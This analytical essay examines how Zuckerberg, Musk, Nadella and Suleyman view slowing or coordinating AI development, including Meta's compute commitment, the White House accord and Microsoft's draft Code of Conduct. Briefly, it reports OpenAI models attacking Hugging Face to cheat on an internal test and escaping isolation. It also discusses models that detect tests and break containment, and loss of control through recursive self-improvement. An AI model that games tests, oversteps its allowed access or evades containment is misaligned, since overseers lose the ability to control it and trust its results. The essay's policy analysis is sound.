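I suspect Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree mainly because they see safety work differently. Zuckerberg treats safety as a series of engineering problems that a lab can find, fix and move on from. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of research on problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. If each safety problem takes only a few weeks to fix, Zuckerberg's policy is workable and an agreement to slow down is mostly a nuisance.

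This advice is a little awkward coming from Meta, since how much a company loses by slowing down alone depends on how hard its competitors press ahead. Four weeks after the post, Meta released Muse Wonder, and Zuckerberg said he expected the company's model development to speed up by "quite a bit". Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, applies the weakest-link idea from game theory, in which a slowdown is only as effective as its least willing participant, so Meta's refusal could mean no slowdown at all. This claim is too strong for a company far behind the leading labs, but it becomes more accurate as the company catches up, and Meta is now close to them.

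### Whether rivals should agree on a pace

There is a good case against letting AI companies agree among themselves how fast to develop AI. In most industries, competitors who agree to hold back their products are a cartel. Customers get less for their money, and the companies that were ahead when the agreement began can more easily stay ahead. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said on the day of Zuckerberg's post that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. All three were ahead of Meta at the time. Even if they were acting in good faith, it is understandable that a company outside the group would object.

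Zuckerberg also sees harm in delay. He thinks the benefits of spreading AI widely exceed the risks "by quite a margin", Quartz (2026) reported in July. If he is right, each month of delay deprives people of some benefit, even if nobody can identify the particular cure or business they missed. In an interview about Muse, he repeated his objection to labs that withhold their best models, calling the practice "quite dangerous", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*.

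Zuckerberg's position also has the advantage that separate judgments protect against shared mistakes. If every lab follows the same safety standard and it is wrong, they all make the same mistake. For ordinary mistakes, this is a strong reason to let each lab decide, because other labs can learn from one lab's error.

This argument is much weaker for mistakes that can't be undone, because a single bad judgment is enough to cause lasting harm. Suppose five labs each develop a model that is too dangerous to train further, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them continues training is about 23%. Adding more independent labs raises that chance, even if each one is responsible.

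The cartel objection applies to private agreements but much less, if at all, to laws. A legislature can set a limit in public, apply it to every company and repeal it later. Amodei now says that "the only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law". Zuckerberg could still object that such a law might hold back American companies while foreign ones carry on, but in his post he argues instead from the incentives that labs already have.

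### The Muse delay

The Muse product that Meta delayed was an agent, though Mathur describes it as a model. The name covers both an app and a family of models. Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet* describes Muse as an AI agent with its own computer that works for its user around the clock. Meta released the agent on 8 September. It ran on the Muse Spark models, the first of which had been available to the public since April, so Meta held back a product built on models that people could already use.

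Zuckerberg has said the delay lasted "several months", and his AI chief, Alexandr Wang, has said "months". Neither gave an exact number of months or an original launch date in these statements. If "several" means at least three, Meta had planned to launch Muse by early June.

It is also unclear what Meta fixed. Zuckerberg wrote only that its engineers had worked on safety and security and that he was proud of the "security foundations". The work may have included a feature of the finished product that keeps each user's agent and data on a dedicated virtual machine, a walled-off computer simulated in software, to limit how far damage can spread. Some problems evidently remained. Amazon blocked Muse from its shopping site, citing privacy and security risks, though it also has commercial reasons to keep out a rival's shopping agent. By October, Meta was promising a version that would keep Meta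 itself from seeing users' data and conversations, which suggests that the launch version did not.

Slow progress may also have contributed to the delay. In July 2026, The Decoder reported, citing Reuters, that Zuckerberg had told staff the "trajectory of the agentic development" over at least the previous four months had not accelerated as Meta had expected. He added that the company's bets on its new structure "haven't come to fruition yet". Those four months overlap with the delay. The safety explanation could still be true, since a team can fix security holes while waiting for a better agent. But it is hard to tell how much Meta gave up for safety, because a company loses little by holding back a product that isn't ready.

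At most, the delay is a precedent for something smaller than what Amodei wants. It shows that Meta will postpone a consumer product for months when it sees a problem, and the app's success suggests that Meta lost little by waiting. Both points support Zuckerberg, but they don't show whether Meta would stop training a model. There is no sign that Meta slowed the training of its models while it held Muse back, and it released Muse Wonder five weeks after the agent.

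### The commitment on computing power

Zuckerberg's other proof, devoting most of a lab's computing power to uses other than recursive self-improvement, could matter much more. AI systems need computing power to run experiments and train their successors, so self-improvement would slow if every lab did this. By suggesting that other labs do the same, Zuckerberg is in effect proposing an industry-wide limit that each company adopts on its own.

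Neither Zuckerberg's August essay nor the September post gives a percentage for the "significant majority", defines it, or includes a way to check it. In November, Wang wrote that Zuckerberg had called on all labs, "including our own", to give the "vast majority" to people and customers, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. "Vast" sounds larger than "significant", but a call is weaker than a commitment that Meta has already made.

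The missing definition is a bigger problem than the missing number. Meta trained Muse Wonder to power its assistant, which presumably counts as serving people, but the model is also good at coding, and Meta's researchers could use it to build the next one. It is unclear whether the computing power used to train it counts as a permitted use. It is also unclear what the total includes. Some 3.64 billion people use Meta's apps every day, and if the total includes the machines used to select what they see on Facebook and Instagram, Meta may already have been meeting its commitment when it made it.

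The commitment also sets a share of Meta's infrastructure, so it doesn't cap the amount left over. *Muse Wonder* (2026), an episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint, puts Meta's AI infrastructure at more than five gigawatts of power. If "significant majority" means 80%, the remaining fifth is at least one gigawatt, and Meta could double that by doubling its infrastructure without breaching the commitment. Zuckerberg also expects the efficiency of running Muse to improve more than tenfold over the next year. Unless people use their agents far more, this will free machines that had been serving them, and the commitment would begin to constrain Meta when it decides what to do with those machines.

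Meta could fix all of this by publishing a percentage, saying which kinds of work fall on each side, and letting outsiders inspect the records. It would then have something close to a speed limit on self-improvement, enforced by someone much like an embedded evaluator. Until Meta does this, other labs cannot tell whether it is keeping the commitment, so they have little reason to copy it.

### The price of being late

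Zuckerberg's post discusses the incentives to be careful, but he has spoken frankly elsewhere about the incentive to hurry. In September 2025 he told the journalist Alex Heath that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be a smaller risk for Meta than being late to superintelligence (Fortune, 2025). A year later, on the Cheeky Pint podcast, he recalled deciding at the end of 2025 to commit "$100 billion, $200 billion" when, as he put it, "we haven't seen the models yet".

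Set these sums beside the liability that is supposed to restrain him. The settlement over children and teenagers, which is enormous by ordinary standards, comes to about a tenth of the amount that he would rather waste than be late. A manager who shares his priorities would accept quite a lot of legal risk to avoid losing a year. (He was comparing overspending with missing superintelligence, not with a safety delay of a few weeks, and he could consistently accept many short delays. The comparison bites when the delay is long enough to cost Meta its position.)

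Zuckerberg's opposition to a coordinated slowdown probably never depended much on how fast he thought AI was progressing. His July remark about agents fits a belief that progress was already slow, and the summer may really have looked different at Meta than at Anthropic. By October he expected faster progress, yet in the same interview he again rejected a coordinated slowdown.

### Wang's warning in November

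In his August essay, Zuckerberg found it "surprising that the discourse from many developing AI is so filled with doom". By November his own AI chief, Wang, was also voicing concern. A mathematician at Anthropic had claimed to have proved a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, the Riemann Hypothesis, with Claude's help. Other mathematicians had not yet checked the proof (Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). On 22 November Wang wrote on X that superintelligence was arriving and that models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all AI research. He found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement".

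This is much closer to Amodei's diagnosis than to normal guardrails. Wang also criticised people in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe. He thought a good outcome "likely involves the whole industry taking meaningfully different actions" from its default path, which is hard to reconcile with the view that each lab can look after itself. However, he did not call for a pause or a common pace, and the word "unconstrained" leaves room for constrained self-improvement, which Zuckerberg's commitment on computing power allows.

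The post drew millions of views and alarmed people on both the left and the right. Wang replied that he was saying "this path is not inevitable" and that leadership mattered more than ever (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). As evidence of Meta's leadership, he cited the Muse delay, Zuckerberg's call on computing power, and Meta's part in the White House accord on superintelligence, a voluntary agreement on self-regulation that its main rivals also signed. So Meta will coordinate with its rivals on some things, though not on speed. All three examples date from September or earlier, and Wang announced no new restraint with the new warning.

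## Why does Musk endorse slowing down and keep building?

Elon Musk has supported calls to slow AI development, on and off, since March 2023. Over the same years he founded xAI, merged it into SpaceX and promised to overtake every rival. Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown and acts accordingly, but Musk's actions fit his statements only if he holds certain beliefs. Whether he would join a pause depends on which of those beliefs he holds.

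### The pause letter and the founding of xAI

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Musk was one of the best-known signatories.

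He had incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March, less than two weeks earlier, though the press did not report it until April. The pause would not have held the new company back, because it had no model and could have spent the six months working towards GPT-4's level while OpenAI paused.

This doesn't prove that Musk was insincere. Many researchers with nothing to gain signed the same letter, and he had worried about AI for years. According to TechYes' *Here we are in 2026 and ai is scary smart* (2026), he testified in 2026 that he had warned President Obama about AI long before it was a serious concern, and that in 2015 he had many dinners to discuss AI safety, including with Sam Altman.

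Musk announced xAI in July 2023 and explained it two days later in a live audio discussion on Twitter. He said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but a pause did not seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it well. The company's stated purpose is to understand the universe. Musk argued that this would also make its AI safe, because an AI that was as curious as possible would find a universe with people in it more interesting than one without them. That is a guess about what such a system would want, and curiosity does not always protect its subject, since it has led people to dissect animals as well as preserve them.

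He gave a shorter version of the argument in June 2025, at an event for young founders held by the start-up investor Y Combinator. He said that AI was coming whether or not he worked on it, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

### A bill that would have bound xAI

In August 2024 Musk said that California should probably pass SB 1047, an AI safety bill. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and let outside auditors check their compliance. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

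Musk's support for the bill is the best evidence that he means what he says about safety. By then xAI was building a very large data centre to train its models, so the bill would have applied to it as well as to its rivals. But the bill would not have slowed anyone much, because a developer with a good safety plan could have trained models as quickly as it liked. Musk's support therefore shows that he would accept rules that bind everyone, but not that he would accept a limit on speed.

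In the same year he said AI had a 10 to 20% chance of destroying humanity. Someone who believes this should be willing to give up a great deal to lower the risk, if he thinks he can.

### From "if I could" to "we probably shouldn't"

As late as December 2025, Musk told the podcaster Katie Miller, "If I could, I would certainly slow down AI and robotics, but I can't," according to a transcript published by The Singju Post. He complained that people confuse what he predicts with what he wants, a distinction Starkville Daily News (2025) also reported.

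The following year he gave a reason why he couldn't. He was testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded as a nonprofit and accuses of abandoning that purpose. "There is no agreement to limit AI," he said, and so a number of companies, mostly American, along with China, were speeding up. (He was testifying against a competitor and had some interest in making the race sound dangerous, but he had been saying similar things for years.)

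By July, Musk was no longer sure that he would stop AI even if he could. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, interviewed him, and CEOInterviews.AI published part of the transcript as *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He thought people were unlikely to still be in control in ten years, because the gap between AI and humans would be far greater than that between humans and chimpanzees, and nobody expects chimpanzees to be in charge.

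Minton Beddoes reminded Musk of his 10 to 20% estimate and said he now seemed very relaxed. He replied that the risk was "not zero", that he had decided to look on the bright side, and that he saw no way to stop the momentum of AI and robots. He added that people probably shouldn't press a stop button even if they had one, because he thought the most likely outcome was "incredible abundance for all". When she asked again whether the figure still held, he talked about the heat death of the universe. The summary published with the transcript attributes the old estimate to him, but in the exchange only the interviewer gives the number.

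His reason for leaving the button alone is not a good one if he still believes anything like that estimate. Even if a good outcome is the most likely one, the chance of disaster can still be large, and the case for a delay depends on how much it would reduce that chance. About 60 million people die each year, out of a little over 8 billion. Even if superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would save lives on balance if the delay cut the chance of human extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point, counting only people alive today. Amodei, who thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, presumably expects a larger reduction than that.

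Musk's answer makes more sense if the button would stop AI permanently, because the world would then lose the abundance as well as the danger. He may have meant that, and if so, he could still favour a temporary pause or a slower pace.

He also told Minton Beddoes that he created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which then had more or less a monopoly on AI. OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic, which now leads the field. All this accelerated AI, which he says he had not really intended. He concluded that he could "be sad about it or join the club". This is the participant's argument again, but he says much less about his participation making AI safer. According to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, he sees himself as a modern Cassandra, better than most at predicting the future but doomed to be disbelieved. A person who thinks nobody listens to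 his warnings has little reason to keep organising around them.

### Peer review between rivals

In the same interview, Musk proposed that the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, according to *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Each company would also give its competitors a week or two of early access to a new model so that they could "keep each other honest". The government would act only if somebody flagged a security problem that the developer was not working to fix. Musk wanted this to begin immediately, because even six months would be a long time to wait at the current rate of progress.

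The interviewer asked whether Musk could do this with people he dislikes. Musk was fighting Altman in court and on social media, but he answered, "if we have to talk, we'll talk", and said they should set aside personal differences for the good of the world. By his own account, then, personal hostility probably wouldn't keep him out of an agreement.

Rival labs would make useful reviewers in some ways, because they understand the technology and have reason to look for faults. They also have reason to exaggerate the faults they find, or to go easy on one another in the hope of the same treatment. The more serious problem is that the review comes after training, just before release. That would have been too late to prevent OpenAI's models from attacking Hugging Face, which they did to cheat on an internal test. (Musk recorded the interview the day before OpenAI disclosed the attack.) The reviews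 also wouldn't slow progress much, since each would delay a release by a week or two while the developer kept training its next model.

Companies that trail the frontier would gain the most from early access. On 9 July, two weeks before the interview came out, Musk admitted that Anthropic was ahead (Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*). Under his plan, xAI would have been able to study Anthropic's best model before Anthropic's customers had access to it.

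Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share information about threats through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that xAI was not a member. Musk might reply that the forum's members don't show one another unreleased models and that he wants something stronger. Still, if xAI wanted regular safety calls with its rivals, it could have started by joining the forum.

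### "Dario is right"

A month later Musk told employees of Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that AI would inevitably become impossible for people to control. He gave this as the reason SpaceX had to build the technology before anyone else, according to *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information. Landymore objects that if nobody can control such an AI, it makes no difference who builds it first.

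That is a fair objection to the argument as he reports it. But Antena 3's *Elon Musk spune că „umanitatea nu va mai putea controla inteligența artificială* gives a different version of the same speech, in which Musk wanted his company to be the first to build a technology that would control AI automatically. If he said this, his argument was at least coherent, because people who cannot supervise a superintelligence might be able to with the help of other machines. Neither account is first-hand, so the exact wording may not be reliable. In both versions, Musk uses the danger of AI as a reason to hurry.

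On 12 September, within hours of Amodei's essay on pacing, Musk replied on X, "Dario is right." Altman also agreed and promised embedded evaluators. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports no such promise from Musk.

Musk's endorsement doesn't commit xAI to anything. It includes no date, action or condition, and it doesn't specify which part of Amodei's essay he agreed with. Amodei argued that AI is advancing dangerously fast, proposed three separate steps, and said that a pause had made little sense in 2023. Musk was probably endorsing the general idea that AI should develop more slowly, not Amodei's criticism of a letter Musk himself had signed. That is compatible with what Musk said in July, and Amodei doesn't want to stop development either. Amodei has come to support slowing down since 2023, and Musk has become doubtful about stopping,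 so they now roughly agree on pacing.

President Trump rejected pacing almost immediately and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Grech (2026) writes in *Dario Is Right* that Musk's three-word reply required no sacrifice from him and that, as of 17 September, Musk had not defended it since Trump spoke.

On 24 September, twelve days after agreeing that the industry should slow down, Musk wrote that he was cautiously optimistic that SpaceX would match the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI in two to three months. A user pointed out that both companies might have better models by then. Musk answered that SpaceX would "keep accelerating" and could take "pole position" in about six months if it kept improving at the same rate, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight*.

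### What Musk has signed

Musk did make one commitment for xAI that month, when he, Trump and five other technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to make sure that the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will each assess whether this monitoring works, and a committee of independent directors will oversee the arrangement. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported.

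The accord goes well beyond three words on X. It includes the regular meetings that Musk proposed in July, and in November Amodei counted it as support for steps similar to embedded evaluators. But an auditor who assesses a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator who works inside the company like an employee. The accord carries no penalties and makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, according to Tesla Mag's *Accord sur la superintelligence* (2026). That is close to the view of Zuckerberg, who also signed it. None of the measures that either outlet lists would limit how fast a company may develop its models.

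Speaking about jobs and medicine after the signing, Musk said that "by far the most likely outcome is an age of abundance", with a "universal high income" for everyone and better medical care than anyone has today, according to Financial Express' *Trump renames AI to ‘Super Intelligence’*.

He was equally confident about the technology on 28 November, when he wrote that superintelligence and robots would vastly exceed "all human activity". He was replying to a fund manager who was bearish on SpaceX and Tesla, and his only reservation was about the timing of investments (am730, *「AI股神」看淡SpaceX及Tesla 馬斯克反擊借旗下AI爆粗嘲諷*, 2026). Two days later Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model until January at the earliest. Musk had forecast in September that xAI would match its rivals' September models between late November and late December, so Anthropic's delay came at about the time he most hoped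 to catch up.

### An argument that would make him consistent

Musk has never set out his position in full, but his statements up to 2025 suggest a defensible argument. On this argument, a general pause would be good for humanity, but it won't happen because nobody can get every developer to agree. If xAI stopped alone, the others would still build superintelligence almost as soon. It matters who builds it, since some developers will take more care than others. A person who worries about safety should therefore build at the frontier and support a general pause whenever one becomes possible.

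Someone who reasoned like this would sign the 2023 letter, found a lab in the same month and back SB 1047 without contradiction. He would refuse to stop alone but join a pause that included everyone and that inspectors could verify.

Some made-up numbers illustrate why inspection matters. Suppose Musk gives a score of 10 to a pause that everyone keeps, 4 to a race among all the developers, and 2 to stopping alone while the others race. Suppose he gives 8 to racing while the others stop, because he would win but the danger would remain. Joining the pause then gains him 2 points if the others keep it and loses him 2 if they cheat. So he should join if he thinks the others are more likely than not to comply, and good inspectors could persuade him of that.

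If he cares more about winning and rates continuing to race alone at 12, he does better by racing whatever the others do, and no report on their compliance will change his mind. He would stop only if a law or some other penalty made racing worth less to him. It is hard to tell from Musk's public statements which case describes him, so a government that wanted him to join a pause would be wise to prepare penalties as well as inspectors.

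Two parts of the argument look weak in his case. One is the belief that a general pause would be good, which he seemed to give up in July when he said that people probably shouldn't press a stop button. He may still believe it if he meant a permanent stop, but if he meant any stop, he no longer holds the view that made his position consistent.

The other is the claim that AI will be safer if he builds it. His own history counts against this. He helped to found OpenAI so that Google would not control AI alone, and by his own account this sped up the race. He then founded xAI for much the same reason. Someone who had learned from the first attempt would want good grounds for expecting a different result from the second. xAI's products don't supply them. Landymore recalls that Grok repeated racist beliefs and called itself an incarnation of Adolf Hitler. These failures are far from the loss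 of control that Musk fears, but they are poor evidence that xAI takes more care than its rivals. (Its written safety framework is a separate matter.)

The choice between spectator and participant is also misleading because it ignores how much a participant speeds up the race. A small lab's effect might be negligible, but Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX would keep accumulating more computing power than any competitor in AI, Antena 3 reports. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he predicted that within about five years SpaceX would launch more AI computing power into space each year than the total then operating on Earth, according to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. If he is even roughly right, he will be one of the main causes of the progress he says he cannot stop.

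Musk even has some power over the leading lab. Mint's *Elon Musk stuns with a U-turn on Anthropic* reports that Anthropic rents more than 300 megawatts of computing capacity from SpaceX, and that either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice. Musk has promised never to cut Anthropic off "in a way that hurt them badly", which is decent of him as a supplier, and Anthropic could probably find much of the capacity elsewhere. But the contract still makes his claim that "even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't" less true of Anthropic than of AI as a whole.

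### Self-interest

A more cynical explanation is that Musk supports slowing down because his rivals are ahead, and several of the dates fit. He signed the pause letter when xAI was new and had no model to pause. He proposed early access to competitors' models two weeks after conceding that Anthropic led the field, and agreed with Amodei two months after that.

Other evidence fits badly with the idea that Musk endorses slowing down to hold back his rivals. SB 1047 would have bound xAI too. In July 2026, when xAI was behind, Musk said that people probably shouldn't press a stop button that froze everyone's research, even though it would at least have prevented the leaders from pulling further ahead. And if he had wanted to use Amodei's essay to hold back Anthropic and OpenAI, he could have done more than endorse it in three words. He could have campaigned for it, or offered to match their commitments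 in exchange for a limit on the pace of development.

Musk also makes money when Anthropic grows. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's later filings put its possible spending on SpaceX computing at up to $120.5 billion. SpaceX's whole AI business took in about $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, less than three months of Anthropic's rent at the full rate. A short delay would hardly affect this income, since Anthropic needs computing power to serve its customers as well as to train models. A slowdown of a year or two might lead it to rent less, which would help Musk as a competitor but reduce SpaceX's income.

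If the self-interested explanation is right, Musk's support for slowing down should fade as xAI catches up. He has forecast that xAI could lead the field by late March 2027. If it does and he still asks for limits that would bind him, that explanation will have been wrong.

### Concern that loses to competition

The explanation that best fits the dates is that Musk's concern is real, but he sets it aside whenever acting on it would mean losing his place in the AI race. This explains why he has warned about AI for so long, starting well before he had an AI company to protect, and why each warning came before or alongside a decision to build faster. It also explains the change in his tone. He can't easily keep believing both that AI may well destroy humanity and that he should build it as quickly as possible, and optimism makes that conflict easier to bear. Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon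 Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that Musk was already saying in July 2025 that he wanted to be there to see what happened even if AI proved bad for humanity.

On this view, Musk will accept measures that burden xAI little or that a government applies to everyone, but he won't voluntarily let xAI fall behind its competitors. His behavior so far fits this view. He supported SB 1047, signed the accord and promised to keep accelerating. If the leading labs offered him a general, well-inspected pause, he might join, but he would be tempted to find fault with the inspections, especially if xAI were about to take the lead.

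## What do Nadella and Suleyman mean by deliberate pacing?

Satya Nadella replied to Amodei on 13 September 2026, the day after the essay on pacing appeared. He wrote on X that Microsoft welcomes the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right as the design goal", according to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*. He didn't say how much more slowly AI should develop, for how long, or who would decide that a model's alignment was good enough.

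Nadella's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has gone further, saying that developers should stop altogether if they can't keep their systems under control. What Microsoft would do therefore depends on how far Nadella agrees with him and on what each of them means by control.

### Nadella's post of 13 September

Raj (2026), in *AI must help humanity or it's not worth pursuing*, quotes much of the post. Nadella begins by saying that AI isn't worth pursuing if it is "not helping humanity and under human control". Almost anyone in the industry could agree with this, including Zuckerberg. But the condition is hard to apply, because nobody can check whether a model is under human control until somebody has built it. By then the company has paid for the training and has customers waiting, which makes it harder to decide that the work wasn't worth pursuing. Nadella doesn't name a test that a model must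 pass, or promise to stop if one fails.

He then writes that companies need to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI" across countries, communities and firms, with room for both closed and open-source models. This is compatible with pacing, because hospitals and schools could spend years learning to use today's models well while the labs improved frontier models slowly or not at all.

But Nadella wants companies to do more than use today's models. He wants each one to have its own "continuous learning loop", which he calls a "hill-climbing machine", and to keep what it knows in model weights it controls. An insurer that trains a model on its own claims data will not advance the frontier, but if thousands of firms did this, a pause would be harder to police, because inspectors would have to distinguish ordinary business training from attempts to build a more capable general model.

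He has commercial reasons to want this. IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future* reported on a long essay in June in which he warned of a world where companies cede value to a few models that "eat everything they see". He also complains, according to NDTV, that businesses pay for AI twice, in money and in the knowledge they give away through their prompts and corrections. The Decoder suspects he is worried because OpenAI and Anthropic may have models that others can't easily match, which could produce the kind of concentration Microsoft "usually claims for itself". Microsoft sells the cloud services on which other firms would build their learning loops. The warning could still be right, but a Microsoft chief executive would probably have given it even if nobody had worried about losing control of AI.

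Nadella then turns to safety. He welcomes research, pacing and embedded evaluators, and wants mechanisms instead of "just talk". But unlike Altman, he didn't promise to let evaluators into his own company.

He closes with "the approach we are taking", which consists of broad access and choice at every layer of AI technology, customers' control of their own models and learning loops, and a Code of Conduct for Microsoft's MAI models. He doesn't include pacing or evaluators. NDTV's reading, that he wants the industry to slow down enough to get the safety mechanisms right but is not calling for a halt, is a fair account of what he endorsed. But he committed Microsoft to only one new thing, publishing the Code for public consultation, which it did the next day.

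### Who would set the pace

Nadella also says that "this cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" and needs broad representation from countries, academia and the rest of the industry. It isn't obvious what "this" refers to. Raj takes it to mean the development of superintelligence, which would make Nadella's complaint about centralisation roughly the same as Zuckerberg's. Free Press Journal takes it to mean the governance of frontier AI. The second reading seems slightly more natural, because both reports place the sentence after his remarks on pacing and evaluators.

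If Nadella meant only that many companies should build advanced AI, he could support a temporary limit agreed among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But he would have a reason to reject that agreement, however sensible its terms, if he meant that no small group should set the rules. Microsoft could then welcome pacing in principle but decline to join the first agreement likely to be reached. An agreement with broad representation would be more legitimate but take longer, and Amodei fears a serious attack within six to twelve months.

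Suleyman seemed less concerned than Nadella about who would take part in the discussion. In a Reuters interview published the day after Nadella's post and carried in The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, he called the attack on Hugging Face "a warning shot". He said it was "clearly now time to coordinate among the labs" to make sure that people have control of the technology. On pacing, he thought it was a good time for everybody to have the conversation and "take a breath". He was warmer than Nadella and treated the labs as the natural people to start, but he was no more specific about what Microsoft would do.

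### What is humanist superintelligence?

In November 2023, before he joined Microsoft, Suleyman told journalists at the British government's AI safety summit that he didn't rule out a pause. He thought people would have to consider one seriously within about five years.

Two years later, on 6 November 2025, Suleyman announced a new superintelligence team at Microsoft and explained its purpose in an essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. Microsoft had just revised an agreement with OpenAI. The earlier terms had barred Microsoft from pursuing AI of human-level generality and capped the size of the models it could train, Fortune (2025) reported.

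Suleyman describes ordinary superintelligence as AI that far exceeds human performance at all tasks and can probably keep improving itself. Developers would have to contain such a system, which means securing and controlling it, and also align it, by which he means making it care enough about humans not to harm them. Because the system would keep changing, they would have to do both "constantly, in perpetuity", and so would every start-up, government and commercial lab with a similar system. He writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how anyone could guarantee that this was safe.

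Suleyman proposes building what he calls humanist superintelligence instead of a ban. He defines it as incredibly advanced AI that always works in the service of people. It tends to specialise in particular domains and has limits on its autonomy. His best example is in medicine, where Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, while human doctors solved about 20% at most. He argues that several specialised systems of this kind would be easier to contain and align than one that could do everything.

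In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, an article for Project Syndicate, Suleyman (2025) opposes a system that can "endlessly improve and run away with itself" for whatever purpose it eventually arrives at, and wants AI to remain subordinate to humanity forever. He also told Semafor that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission" (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*).

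Suleyman admits that caution can be a disadvantage, because less safe kinds of superintelligence may be quicker to develop and freer to operate. He calls this a collective action problem and thinks solving it will take meaningful coordination among companies and governments. Amodei made a similar argument ten months later. Zuckerberg, by contrast, thinks each lab's own incentives will solve most of the problem.

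But the essay is also partly a job advertisement. Suleyman rejects the idea of a race, but says he wants his team to be the best place in the world to build AI, "bar none", and that a new cluster of advanced chips is already running. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) presented the launch as a sign that Microsoft meant to catch up in the race for general AI.

### Why containment comes first

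In January 2026 Suleyman argued that containment has to come before alignment. That order makes sense if developers can't reliably tell what an AI system's goals are. If they have limited what the system can reach, a mistake about its goals may do little damage, and researchers can study and correct it.

Suppose tests miss one dangerous model in ten, and containment fails to hold one in ten. If the failures are independent, only one dangerous model in a hundred gets past both safeguards. But the same skills may defeat both. A model that can detect a test and behave well during it may also be able to find a hole in its enclosure. In the worst case, every dangerous model that passes the tests also escapes, so one in ten still gets past both. Containment is therefore most valuable when it doesn't depend on the model being less capable than the people who built the enclosure, and this gets harder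 to achieve as models improve.

It is less clear whether putting containment first would slow anyone down. If a company may train a model only after building an enclosure strong enough to hold it, a company that falls behind on containment has to wait. But a company that trusts its enclosure may also feel free to train models whose goals it doesn't understand, sincerely believing that it needn't solve alignment yet because the models can't get out. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out even though OpenAI had isolated them.

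### The Code of Conduct

The Code is Microsoft's attempt to turn these ideas into rules. Suleyman told Reuters that it had been in development for five to six months, so Microsoft began writing it well before Amodei's essay and before the Hugging Face attack. Microsoft published the 37-page draft on 14 September 2026 for six weeks of public consultation. It planned to release a revised version by the end of the year and use it to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Microsoft had not trained any of its existing models on the draft.

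According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), a model must obey the Code first, then the business that operates it, then the individual user. Neither the business nor the user can switch off the "Absolute Constraints" or the "Human Control Requirements". The constraints forbid such things as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out offensive cyberattacks. The requirements oblige a model to accept interruption, correction and shutdown. They also forbid it to set its own goals, give itself more access, get around the restrictions of its environment, hide what it has done from auditors, or keep working after its authorisation runs out.

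A model should fail a task it can't finish without breaking a rule, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. This is a sensible response to the attack on Hugging Face, because a model that had really learned to prefer failure would have given up on the task.

InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that Microsoft also won't allow models to communicate in ways people can't plainly understand, either in their own reasoning or in exchanges with other AI systems. The rule is meant to let researchers or automated monitors follow what the models are doing. Microsoft may be giving up some performance, because models might work faster or better if they could reason and communicate in a form that people can't read.

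Microsoft plans to test for 15 basic behaviours, but this work is at an early stage. The first examples are synthetic conversations that Microsoft wrote with one of its own models, MAI-Thinking-1. In one, a user wants an emotional bond and the system has to make clear that it is artificial. In another, the system has to stop a file transfer without deciding on its own to undo the part it has already finished. Both are reasonable tests, but a model could pass them and still behave badly as one of a thousand agents with internet access.

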